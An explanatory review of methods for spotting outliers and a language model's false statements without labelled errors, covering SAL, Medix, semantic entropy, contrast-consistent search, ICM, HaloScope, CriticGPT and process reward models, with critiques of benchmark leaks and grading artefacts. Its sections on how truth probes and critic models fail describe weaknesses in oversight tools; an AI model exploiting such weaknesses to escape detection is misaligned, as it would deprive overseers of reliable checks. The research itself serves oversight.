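On the five familiar collections, LoD could improve only slightly on SAL, reducing the average FPR95 from 1.88% to 1.63%. Geng and colleagues therefore added harder tests. In most of these, the outliers are other classes from the same dataset as the inliers. In one, six CIFAR-10 classes are inliers and the other four are outliers. The figures below are again FPR95 with π at 10%.

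| Test | WOODS | SAL | LoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against five other collections | 7.8% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Held-out classes of CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 13.0% | 2.6% |
| Held-out classes of TinyImageNet | 74.6% | 48.4% | 47.6% |

The CIFAR-10 result is impressive, although Geng and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and may have tuned them less carefully than their own. But on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures from ImageNet, all three methods miss close to half of the outliers or more, even though the wild data contains the classes they have to detect.

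Adding more outliers to the unlabelled data barely changes the miss rate. When Geng and colleagues raised the proportion of outliers from 10% to 90%, LoD's miss rate on TinyImageNet fell only from 47.6% to 45.2%, and SAL's rose slightly. A shortage of outliers therefore can't be the main obstacle. The inliers and outliers may overlap in the network's features, as dogs and cats did in the experiment by Li and colleagues, or the network may need more training images to learn the difference.

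### Medix: remove whatever shifts the median

*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients, as SAL does, but replaces SAL's singular vector with a median. For each network weight it considers, it takes the median of the gradients over all wild images, which is less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme values. It then measures how far the list of medians is from the reference gradient of the inliers.

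Medix tests how much removing each wild image would shrink this distance. It removes the images that make the largest difference, recalculates the medians and repeats until further removals barely reduce the distance. The removed images become the candidate outliers, and the last stage again follows SAL. Filtering about 15,000 images took 75 to 91 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

In the main CIFAR-100 experiment, half of the wild images were outliers. Medix had an average FPR95 of 5.4%, compared with 6.7% for WOODS. Abbas and colleagues left SAL out of the comparison. In Geng and colleagues' tests with the same network, collections and mixing proportion, SAL scored 1.4% and LoD 1.05%, so Medix doesn't appear to improve on either. With ImageNet-1K as the inliers and textures as the outliers, Medix was slightly worse than WOODS, at 7.5% against 5.4%.

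In a control experiment, Abbas and colleagues replaced the filter with the maximum softmax probability and kept the rest of the method unchanged. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers, the miss rate rose from 0.2% to 35.4% on house numbers and from 8.0% to 55.5% on textures. Together with the GradNorm result for SAL, this suggests that the quality of the first stage limits how well a two-stage method works.

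The guarantees for Medix are weak where they matter most, because its two error bounds can both be informative only when outliers make up between a third and a half of the wild data. If π is the share of outliers in that data, the bound on the share of outliers that the filter leaves behind includes the term (1 − π)/(2π), which drops below 100% only when π is above one third. When π is 10%, the term is 450%, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 100%. The bound on wrongly removed inliers includes π/(1 − π), which reaches 100% when π is one half. Both bounds also apply to an ideal filter that is given the number of inliers, which can't be determined from the data alone.

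Medix also has settings for how many images to remove at each step and when to stop. Abbas and colleagues chose the settings that maximised outlier detection, a choice that requires labelled outliers. They varied the settings in only one case, with house numbers as the outliers, and the results changed little.

Abbas and colleagues included one test in which the outliers changed from random web images in the wild data to house numbers at test time. Medix missed 41.3% of the house numbers and WOODS missed 69.4%, although their AUROCs were almost equal at 87.3% and 86.8%. Two methods that used no wild data missed fewer house numbers in the paper's main results for the same inliers. KNN+ missed 32.2%, and ASH, a score that prunes and rescales a classifier's activations, missed 21.4%.

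## Can a language model's false statements be found without labelled falsehoods?

A language model in use produces its own wild data in the answers it writes, and it allows checks that have no counterpart for photographs. A developer can ask the model the same question ten times, ask it about a claim and then about the claim's negation, or record the network's activations while it answers. These checks measure agreement, consistency and position in activation space rather than truth, so how well a detector built on them works depends on how closely those measurements match truth for a particular model and set of questions.

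### Asking the same question again

A language model's answers to the same question tend to vary more when it is guessing than when it has learned the fact. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023) uses this variation to identify answers that may be false. In the version that Du and colleagues compared with HaloScope, the developer takes the model's most likely answer and samples ten more. A smaller language model then judges whether each sample supports or contradicts the first answer, with more contradiction making that answer more suspect.

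*Semantic entropy* sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning. "1932" and "It opened in 1932" belong together because each implies the other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the score is

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Suppose a developer asks a model ten times when a bridge opened and gets 1932 six times, 1930 three times and 1923 once. The entropy of the answers is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different years would give 2.30 nats, and ten identical answers would give zero.

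The score is also zero if the model gives the same wrong year ten times, so the detector does not flag the false answer. This is most likely when a misconception is common in the text the model learned from. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, focuses on such misconceptions. In 2024 experiments by Du and colleagues, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 62.2% on TruthfulQA and 73.2% on ordinary trivia questions.

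*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports a more extreme case. One of its detectors measures how much a model's activations vary across ten answers. The detector's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 27%, so false answers usually varied less than true ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to myths that the model states confidently.

A model's answers can also disagree without any of them being false. A well-informed model asked repeatedly to name a French composer may give several correct answers. Repeated sampling is also slow. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that SelfCheckGPT takes about ten minutes of processor time per question with a model of 70 billion parameters.

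### Contrast-consistent search

A claim and its negation can't both be true. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), looks for a direction in a model's activations that respects this rule:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No".
2. Record the activations for both texts. Subtract the average over all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word alone.
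3. Train a linear probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, to minimise the average of the loss below.

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term rewards an output close to zero for one of the two texts. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

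The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that outputs 1 for every true text and 0 for every false one has a loss of zero, and so does a probe with those outputs swapped. Researchers usually report whichever orientation scores better on labelled test data. A few labelled examples would normally be enough to identify the correct orientation.

### Other features pass the same test

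If some of the questions mention a banana, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" on those questions, and the reverse on all others. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe detects only whether a question mentions a banana.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy CCS's consistency structure in this way. A linear probe can use such a feature only if the network's activations represent the right combination of question and answer along one direction, which language models' activations often seem to do.

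The proof does not show which of the many perfect probes training will find. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, training often found whatever feature was most prominent. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about the paper, describes a task in which the probe should learn whether a text is about a company or some other topic. The researchers added a character, Alice, an anti-capitalist who answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half of the trained probes followed Alice's answers rather than the truth.

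Farquhar and colleagues expect the same difficulty to affect later methods, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. In a post about the work, they give a 70% probability that unsupervised consistency methods in general won't be directly helpful.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, require more than consistency within each pair. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels for a whole set of claims such that the model can predict each label from all the others. It tries to maximise

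U = α Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, the other labelled claims) − I

P is the probability the model assigns to label y_i for claim x_i when its prompt contains the other claims and their labels. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked "true", and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I, the search could mark every claim "true", which makes each label easy to predict.

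Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with two pairs of opposite claims, one about whether honesty is more harmless than lying and the other about whether writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Consistency alone allows four labellings. Marking honesty and correct code as the harmless options fits a single concept that the model has learned, so the labels for one pair help to predict the labels for the other. Reversing all four labels would also be coherent, but the model gives that a lower probability because it has learned what the words "true" and "harmless" mean. ICM therefore has a way to choose which set of claims to label true, a choice that CCS leaves open.

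There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen, ICM may still keep the change, which helps it escape from poor early labels, but it does so less often as the search goes on. With the published settings, a change that lowers U by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the first step and an 18% chance at step 2,000.

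The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced. The table shows the resulting accuracy at judging supplied answers as right or wrong. The mathematics results use the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and the TruthfulQA results use the one with 70 billion. The CCS figures come from the best layer and the better orientation.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
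| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |

Wen and colleagues tested whether Llama simply tolerates bad labels by randomly flipping correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. These labels led to worse results than ICM's. ICM also worked on a commercial scale. On average, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with ICM's preference labels matched one trained with human labels, although it was worse at mathematics and coding.

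ICM can't find a concept that isn't already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and had a Llama model judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun isn't part of how the model judges poems. A companion post, also called *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, adds that the method doesn't work with long inputs, because the prompt has to fit many labelled examples.

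### A leak, and simpler methods that do nearly as well

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) reported a serious problem with the TruthfulQA result. ICM's consistency rule for that dataset uses the correct labels, because it requires false answers to the same question to receive the same label and a true answer to receive the opposite one.

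One question is about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the supplied answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which are all wrong. The rule makes the algorithm give all four the same label, so a model that can identify Rome as a capital also labels Saint Petersburg correctly, even with no information about it. The 90.9% therefore overstates what ICM can do without labels. The rule for GSM8K compares only the numerical answers, so the result there doesn't have this problem.

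Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods came close to ICM. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Even with random labels, examples show the model the task's format and subject. A method they call consistent bootstrapping labels some claims, removes contradictions, uses the results as examples in the next prompt and repeats. It recovered 83% to 100% of the gap.

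The simple unsupervised methods no longer nearly matched correct labels on larger datasets. When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by roughly ten percentage points. Most of the simple unsupervised methods gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. A small set of labels mainly brings out what the model can already do, but a large set can probably teach it something new. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at the larger size.

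They tried to reproduce ICM with the published code and settings they had confirmed with Wen and colleagues. On a task that compares two replies to a user, ICM's labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop, but a developer without correct labels can't tell when accuracy peaks.

### Tests with distracting features and rare falsehoods

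Standard benchmarks favour these methods because truth is usually the most prominent difference between the examples, and true and false claims are about equally common. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removed these advantages and tested CCS, several related probes and bootstrapped prompting on Llama 3.1 models. It used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because bootstrapped prompting needs much less compute to produce similarly accurate labels.

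Adding a character who agrees with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. The drop in accuracy seems to depend on how prominent the added feature is to the model.

The result was worse for political statements. Even when the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. Only combinations of many probes avoided this.

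Rare cases were also difficult. Canavan and colleagues tested how well the methods separated malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on sets in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. No method that learned from the commands themselves exceeded an AUROC of 75%. A probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger, which a program can label, reached 87% with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

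The methods were also overconfident about questions that have no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value statements, which should receive scores near the middle of the range. Some methods classified the mathematics solutions well, with AUROCs above 80%, but their scores for the value statements were spread almost as widely as their scores for the mathematics.

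### HaloScope: looking for structure in unlabelled answers

HaloScope doesn't need a negated version of each claim. It applies the filter-and-train approach of SAL to a mixture of true and false answers that the model has written itself:

1. For each question and answer, record the activations f_i at the last word, using a layer near the middle of the network.
2. Subtract the average over all the answers.
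3. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions v_1, v_2, … along which the activations vary most. Each direction has a singular value σ_j that measures the amount of variation.
4. Score each answer by how far it lies from the average along the top k directions:

ζ_i = (1/k) Σ_j σ_j ⟨f_i, v_j⟩²

5. Treat answers above a cut-off as false and the rest as true, and train a small neural network to separate the two groups.

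Du and colleagues expect false answers to lie further from the average because most answers are true. But the decomposition finds the direction in which the answers vary most, whether or not that direction is related to truth. If a tenth of the answers were in French, the main direction might well separate French from English. A similar objection applies to CCS. HaloScope's 100 validation labels therefore matter, because using them to choose settings favours those in which the largest variation happens to match truth.

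The table shows AUROC for answers by LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023. The CCS row is for an improved version that Du and colleagues trained on the model's own answers.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 53.0% | 73.2% | 73.4% | 48.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 62.2% | 73.2% | 63.2% | 73.9% |
| CCS, improved | 68.0% | 63.6% | 51.3% | 80.4% |
| HaloScope | 78.6% | 77.4% | 76.4% | 94.0% |

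On TruthfulQA, HaloScope scored 78.64%, against 81.04% for a classifier trained with a label on every answer. The small difference is impressive but uncertain, since the test set had only about 204 questions. HaloScope scored 76.4% on a different random split. It scored 75.5% when trained on 500 unlabelled answers and 78.6% when trained on 512, and twelve more answers are unlikely to have caused a three-point gain. Chance variation in these experiments is probably as large as the gap between HaloScope and full labelling.

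The directions HaloScope finds in answers to one set of questions can also work on another. When Du and colleagues used directions from TriviaQA answers to sort TruthfulQA's unlabelled answers, HaloScope still reached an AUROC of 76.3% on TruthfulQA.

### How the answers were graded

Every AUROC in the HaloScope table depends on an automatic decision about which answers were true. Du and colleagues used BLEURT, a trained metric of text similarity, and counted an answer as true if it scored above 0.5 against the reference answer. They repeated the TruthfulQA test with ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences.

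HaloScope fell only to 74.2% and still ranked first, but the order of the other detectors changed. Semantic entropy fell from 62.2% to 47.0%, below chance, while a detector based on word overlap between repeated answers rose from 55.7% to 67.8%. The answers and most of the detectors' settings were unchanged, so whether semantic entropy looks useful can depend on the grading method alone.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared such grading with human judgement. Three people assessed each of 200 answers by Mistral-7B to real search queries. They agreed with 40% of the "false" grades from ROUGE and 74% of those from GPT-4o mini, a language model acting as a judge. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so ROUGE is probably more reliable on ordinary samples.

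The next table shows how the change of grader affected three detectors, with results averaged over three question-answering datasets. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were under its own predictions, and EigenScore measures how much the model's activations spread across several answers.

| Detector | Llama, graded by ROUGE | Llama, graded by GPT-4o mini | Mistral, graded by ROUGE | Mistral, graded by GPT-4o mini |
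|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71.5% | 72.5% | 73.7% | 57.0% |
| EigenScore | 76.3% | 68.6% | 81.7% | 65.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 75.1% | 76.0% | 78.2% | 71.2% |

The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on one dataset, where the score fell from 85.2% to 58.4%. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop, which is the difference divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

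Answer length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE gave every answer of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a score below its threshold, whether or not the answer was correct. EigenScore is also strongly correlated with length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral). The detector and the grader therefore agreed about long answers largely because of their length, not their truth.

False answers tended to be longer, so length gives some information about whether an answer is false. When the prompts included five worked examples, the variation in length across ten Llama answers gave an AUROC of 75.1%, close to semantic entropy's 77.3%. With Mistral, the same measure gave 61.0%, compared with 71.3% for average length and 73.2% for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy's advantage is small on either model if the right length measure is chosen, but a developer using semantic entropy doesn't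 have to know in advance which one that is.

*The Illusion of Progress* tested BERTScore, which, like BLEURT, is a similarity metric built on a language model. BERTScore agreed with the judge less well than ROUGE did. The paper didn't test BLEURT or HaloScope, but there is little reason to assume that BLEURT's grades are accurate enough to support HaloScope's exact figures.

### When the prompt contains the answer

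Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a different fault in the data. In four of the six benchmarks they examined, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer, so a detector can succeed by using differences in wording. They built a control that compares only the words of the two answers, without access to the model. It reached an AUROC of 98% on HaluEval, a widely used benchmark.

They then tested 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, a model from late 2024. The table shows AUROC for some of them. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is true. SAPLMA and DRIFT are probes trained on labelled answers. In RAGTruth and HaluBench, models wrote their answers freely, and the answers were labelled afterwards.

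| Detector | Error labels used in training | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | No | 43% | 56% | 54% | 54% |
| HaloScope, reimplemented | No | 50% | 51% | 51% | 67% |
| P(True) | No | 55% | 68% | 55% | 60% |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 54% | 75% | 46% | 91% |
| DRIFT | Yes | 96% | 73% | 47% | 91% |
| Comparison of wording only | n/a | 98% | 69% | n/a | 77% |

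The clearest evidence for the artefact is that DRIFT's score fell from 96% to 62% when the researchers removed the supplied answers from HaluEval and let the model write its own. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say the artefact inflates AUROC by up to 0.43, or 43 percentage points. That figure matches the gap between two different detectors on a medical benchmark, where a combination that could exploit the supplied answers scored 97.9% and the best single detector they counted as free of the artefact scored 54.8%. DRIFT's 34-point fall is a better guide to how much one detector loses without the supplied answers.

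Most label-free detectors in the study, including SelfCheckGPT and HaloScope, already scored near chance on HaluEval, even though the wording there gives the label away, so their scores had little room to fall. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to retrieved documents, the paper reports that every detector scored between 43% and 57%, but its results table lists 78% for the detector based on activation variance. If the RAGTruth test used only the held-out fifth of the data, about 100 answers, chance alone could produce scores from roughly 38% to 62%.

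The poor results for HaloScope and the sampling methods are weaker evidence against those methods than they seem. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their version of HaloScope as scoring reconstruction error, the part of an activation that lies outside the main directions. The original scores the part that lies along those directions and then trains a classifier. The study also tested semantic entropy only indirectly, using probes that try to predict it from the activations of a single answer. These probes take less compute but may lose much of the signal.

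The description of the sampling also seems inconsistent. According to one passage, the repeated answers were random, but according to another, all text was generated at a temperature of zero, a setting at which the model always picks its most likely next word. Ten answers produced that way would be almost identical, so a detector that looks for disagreement among them would find almost none.

HaluBench also has the wording problem, since the control scores 77% on it. That is higher than any label-free detector in the table, but well below the two probes trained with labels, which score 91%.

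### Three different tasks called TruthfulQA

Three studies used TruthfulQA to measure different things, so their results aren't directly comparable. Du and colleagues had LLaMA-2 answer each question and graded its answers by their similarity to reference answers. HaloScope's AUROC on this test was 78.6%. It was 51% when Hussain and Kantarcioglu recorded activations while a model read supplied pairs of answers. Wen and colleagues asked a model to judge answers that came with the dataset, and ICM's accuracy was 90.9%.

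Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, and that changing the benchmark changes the problem. They say three choices matter most: how the benchmark's creators obtained the false statements, what kinds of error the labels distinguish, and whether the labels apply to whole answers, single claims or stretches of text.

The effect is large even within one of these categories. Belikova and Rykov scored a single prediction of which words in an answer were false against annotations of characters, words, entities and sentences, using the usual metric for each. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. They also scored one human annotator's marks against the majority of the other annotators' marks. The result was 0.29 under a metric that requires exact boundaries and 0.65 under one that counts overlapping characters. A detector that scores 0.29 on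 the stricter metric might therefore be as good as a person.

The kind of error matters especially for repeated sampling. Suppose a model summarises a document about a bridge and always adds the correct opening year, which the document doesn't mention. The year is a hallucination in a test of faithfulness, but the summaries agree with each other, so semantic entropy is zero. Weak results on RAGTruth are therefore poor evidence about how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers to factual questions.

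### Which signals hold up, and where?

Semantic entropy is the best-supported label-free signal for short factual questions. When a language model graded the answers, it still had an average AUROC of 76.0% with Llama-3.1-8B and 71.2% with Mistral-7B. That is good enough to rank answers for checking, although by design it misses misconceptions that the model repeats. Both models are small and date from 2024. A stronger model may make fewer random mistakes, so that consistent ones make up a larger share of its errors.

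Coherence methods work on Llama 3.1 when truth is the most prominent difference in the data and both labels are common. ICM's result on mathematics supports this, as do the simpler methods that nearly match it. The results on political statements and rare malicious commands show that performance can fall quickly when those conditions don't hold.

Most of the evidence for HaloScope comes from its creators' experiments with LLaMA-2 and OPT models. Its defenders can fairly say that PARALLAX tested a different algorithm and that the original experiments used answers the model wrote freely, so the prompt contained no false answer to exploit. The grading is harder to defend, because people haven't checked the labels behind the 78.6%.

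Defenders of coherence methods can also reply that ICM uses much more information than the consistency between a claim and its negation, which Farquhar and colleagues proved can't single out truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats coherence as a preference for the labelling that a pretrained model can describe most briefly. Pretraining on a vast amount of text makes the model good at distinguishing natural labellings from arbitrary ones, so a search guided by it should rarely settle on a feature such as the word "banana". The paper calls the full process semi-supervised because the pretrained model has already learned from human text, even though the search for labels is unsupervised.

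This reply is more convincing for arbitrary features than for human beliefs. A popular error is also easy to describe, and the model learned about both the error and the truth from the same text. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed, because people would most want to use these methods where they have no correct labels to check the output against.

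## Can machines supply the error labels?

Coherence methods and HaloScope train a detector without labels showing which statements are false, so it may learn some other feature of the text. Error labels remove that ambiguity, and a program or a second model can sometimes produce them by planting a mistake in a known place, checking whether a line of reasoning leads to a known answer, or comparing a model's answer with evidence. These labels cost less than an annotator's, but some are wrong, and they depend on work that people did earlier.

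### Planting mistakes in code

Anyone who inserts a mistake into correct work knows where it is and what is wrong with it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used this idea at OpenAI to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reads a programming question and an answer and writes comments on the errors. People, not models, planted the bugs:

1. Paid contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written, adding subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review.
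2. They checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.
3. They rated several critiques of the altered code, noting whether each one mentioned the planted bug.
4. A reward model learned to predict the ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Rating critiques of unaltered code would have saved the editing, but the contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no description of a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs also did much worse in automated tests, on both planted and natural bugs.

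On planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

A preferred critique can still be inaccurate. CriticGPT reported non-existent bugs and trivial faults more often than people did. Contractors who edited its comments made fewer such reports than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors working without it.

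### From planted mistakes to natural ones

The fall from over 80% to 63% doesn't by itself show poor transfer, because the natural bugs, all of which a person had already caught, were also easier for the human reviewers. A better comparison is with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training on ordinary data. CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and made fewer false reports than this version, so practice on planted bugs helped with natural ones.

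Before the researchers added a search over many candidate critiques, the training also tended to make CriticGPT leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. At that stage, it could be less thorough on natural bugs than the production version of ChatGPT, which had more training.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, contractors confirmed one serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique. The critic therefore helped identify answers worth rechecking, although most of its reports were not confirmed as serious problems. On difficult competition programming, however, an early critic did not significantly help contractors tell working solutions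 from failing ones.

Planted mistakes can carry clues unrelated to the error itself. The control that compared only the wording of two answers reached 98% on HaluEval, which shows how strong such clues can be. McAleese and colleagues tested for them by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly and the largest did better. But in the tenth of cases where the largest was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so they can't have been relying only on the clues it used.

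McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the bugs, which would save human work and might produce bugs more like those models make themselves. Models already plant errors for tests. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a language model altered the reasoning steps in PRMBench, a benchmark for step-by-step error detection, and people then verified the alterations.

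Evidence on training with artificial errors is less encouraging. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted errors into chains of reasoning and trained several models to detect and correct them. The training did not significantly improve performance, even on simple synthetic tasks. When a model detected its own error, it often repeated the error in the correction. Training on inserted errors transferred poorly to errors the models made themselves, even when the inserted errors covered those well.

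This result doesn't show that a separate detector would fail, because self-correction requires a model to produce the right step as well as notice the wrong one. The training methods also differ, since Wu and colleagues used fixed examples while CriticGPT learned from ratings of model-written critiques. Wu and colleagues think their result helps explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own output has worked better for self-correction.

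### Judging a step by where it leads

If a mathematics problem has a known answer, the steps of a solution can be labelled without planting mistakes. In Math-Shepherd, a method from Wang and colleagues, a model completes a solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often those completions reach the known answer. These labels can train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution.

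Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, applied the method to about 500,000 problems with eight continuations per step. They tried two kinds of label. A *soft* label is the share of a step's continuations that reach the known answer, while a *hard* label marks the step as correct if at least one does.

Suppose a customer buys 12 pens at £3 each and gets £6 off, so the correct total is £30. One solution begins with 12 × 3 = 36, and seven of its eight continuations reach £30, so the soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is "correct". Another solution begins with 12 × 3 = 38. Six of its continuations subtract 6 and reach £32, but two redo the multiplication and reach £30. The soft label is 0.25, and the hard label is again "correct", although the step is wrong.

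The opposite mistake happens on hard problems, where a model may fail eight times from a perfectly good step. If each continuation independently succeeds with probability r, the chance that the hard label is "correct" is

1 − (1 − r)⁸

If each continuation has a 10% chance of reaching the correct answer, the chance that at least one of eight does, and that the step is therefore labelled correct, is about 57%. This is the same whether the success rate is low because the problem is hard or because the step is wrong and the model rarely recovers. With 64 continuations the chance rises to 99.9%, so both the good step and the wrong one are almost always labelled correct. The label reflects the chance of later success, which depends on the model writing the continuations as well as on the step.

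A stricter rule, such as requiring half the continuations to succeed, would reject the wrong step in the pen example. But Zhang and colleagues found that performance worsened as they raised the required share, probably because stricter rules also reject more good steps in hard problems.

### Outcomes, judge models and people compared

Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on labels from outcomes, people, and a judge model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) that checked each step directly. In one test, ProcessBench, a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The test's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. The other test uses the reward model to choose one of eight solutions and checks only the final answer.

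| Source of the labels | Training examples | Finding the wrong step (F1) | Choosing a right answer from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Outcomes, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with less than a third as many examples as the new data, but they came from a different dataset, PRM800K, which covers only one collection of problems. The labels from the judge and from outcomes can be compared more directly because they cover the same solutions.

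The results depended heavily on problem difficulty. On school mathematics, the new outcome labels did better than human ones, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2, but on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, they scored 19.8 against 44.3. The detector trained on them accepted only 54.4% of sound Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.4% for the one trained on the judge's labels, as would be expected if many good steps in hard problems had been labelled "wrong". The detector trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite fault, accepting 95.0% of sound solutions but locating only 4.0% of the errors.

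The ranking is different in the last column of the table, where outcome labels on the new data come first. The differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than any of the four detectors, at 66.2%. Right answers also count in full on this test even when the reasoning is faulty. When Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with right answers by hand, they found many with a wrong step, and more on harder problems. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the detector trained on Math-Shepherd data located an average of 3.8% of the errors, and the one trained on human labels located 38.2%. A developer who tests detectors only by final answers could therefore choose one that is poor at finding errors.

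Outcomes and judges make different mistakes, so their agreement is useful. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which both sources put the error in the same place. This removed about 60% of the data, yet a detector trained on the remainder performed about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They also released a detector of the same size trained with this filter, which scored 73.5, compared with 56.5 for one trained on human labels. Filtered machine labels can therefore train a stronger detector than an existing human-labelled set, but the two training sets differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that a machine label is better than a human one.

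A better judge would probably help further. When Zhang and colleagues used o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, to find the errors directly, it scored 87.9, compared with 61.2 for the judge that had produced their labels.

### Comparing answers with evidence

A judge model can also label factual answers if it has something to compare them with. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, used news questions dated from January 2024 to December 2025. A language model answered each question twice, once with a passage of evidence in the prompt and once without. A second model, GLM-5.1, compared each answer with the evidence, marked the answer as hallucinated or supported, and copied any unsupported words.

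A small classifier, trained on these labels, reads the answering model's internal signals. The answering models were *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, and the signals include which sub-networks the model used. With Gemma 4 as the answering model, the best version of the classifier averaged an AUROC of 91.2% for whole answers and 75.3% for single tokens across five sets of questions. On news from January to June 2026, later than all the training questions, it scored 93.8% for whole answers.

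By comparison, semantic entropy averaged 58.4% on Gemma 4's answers and 77.0% on OLMoE's, a smaller model from 2024. This fits the suspicion that repeated sampling works less well on stronger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

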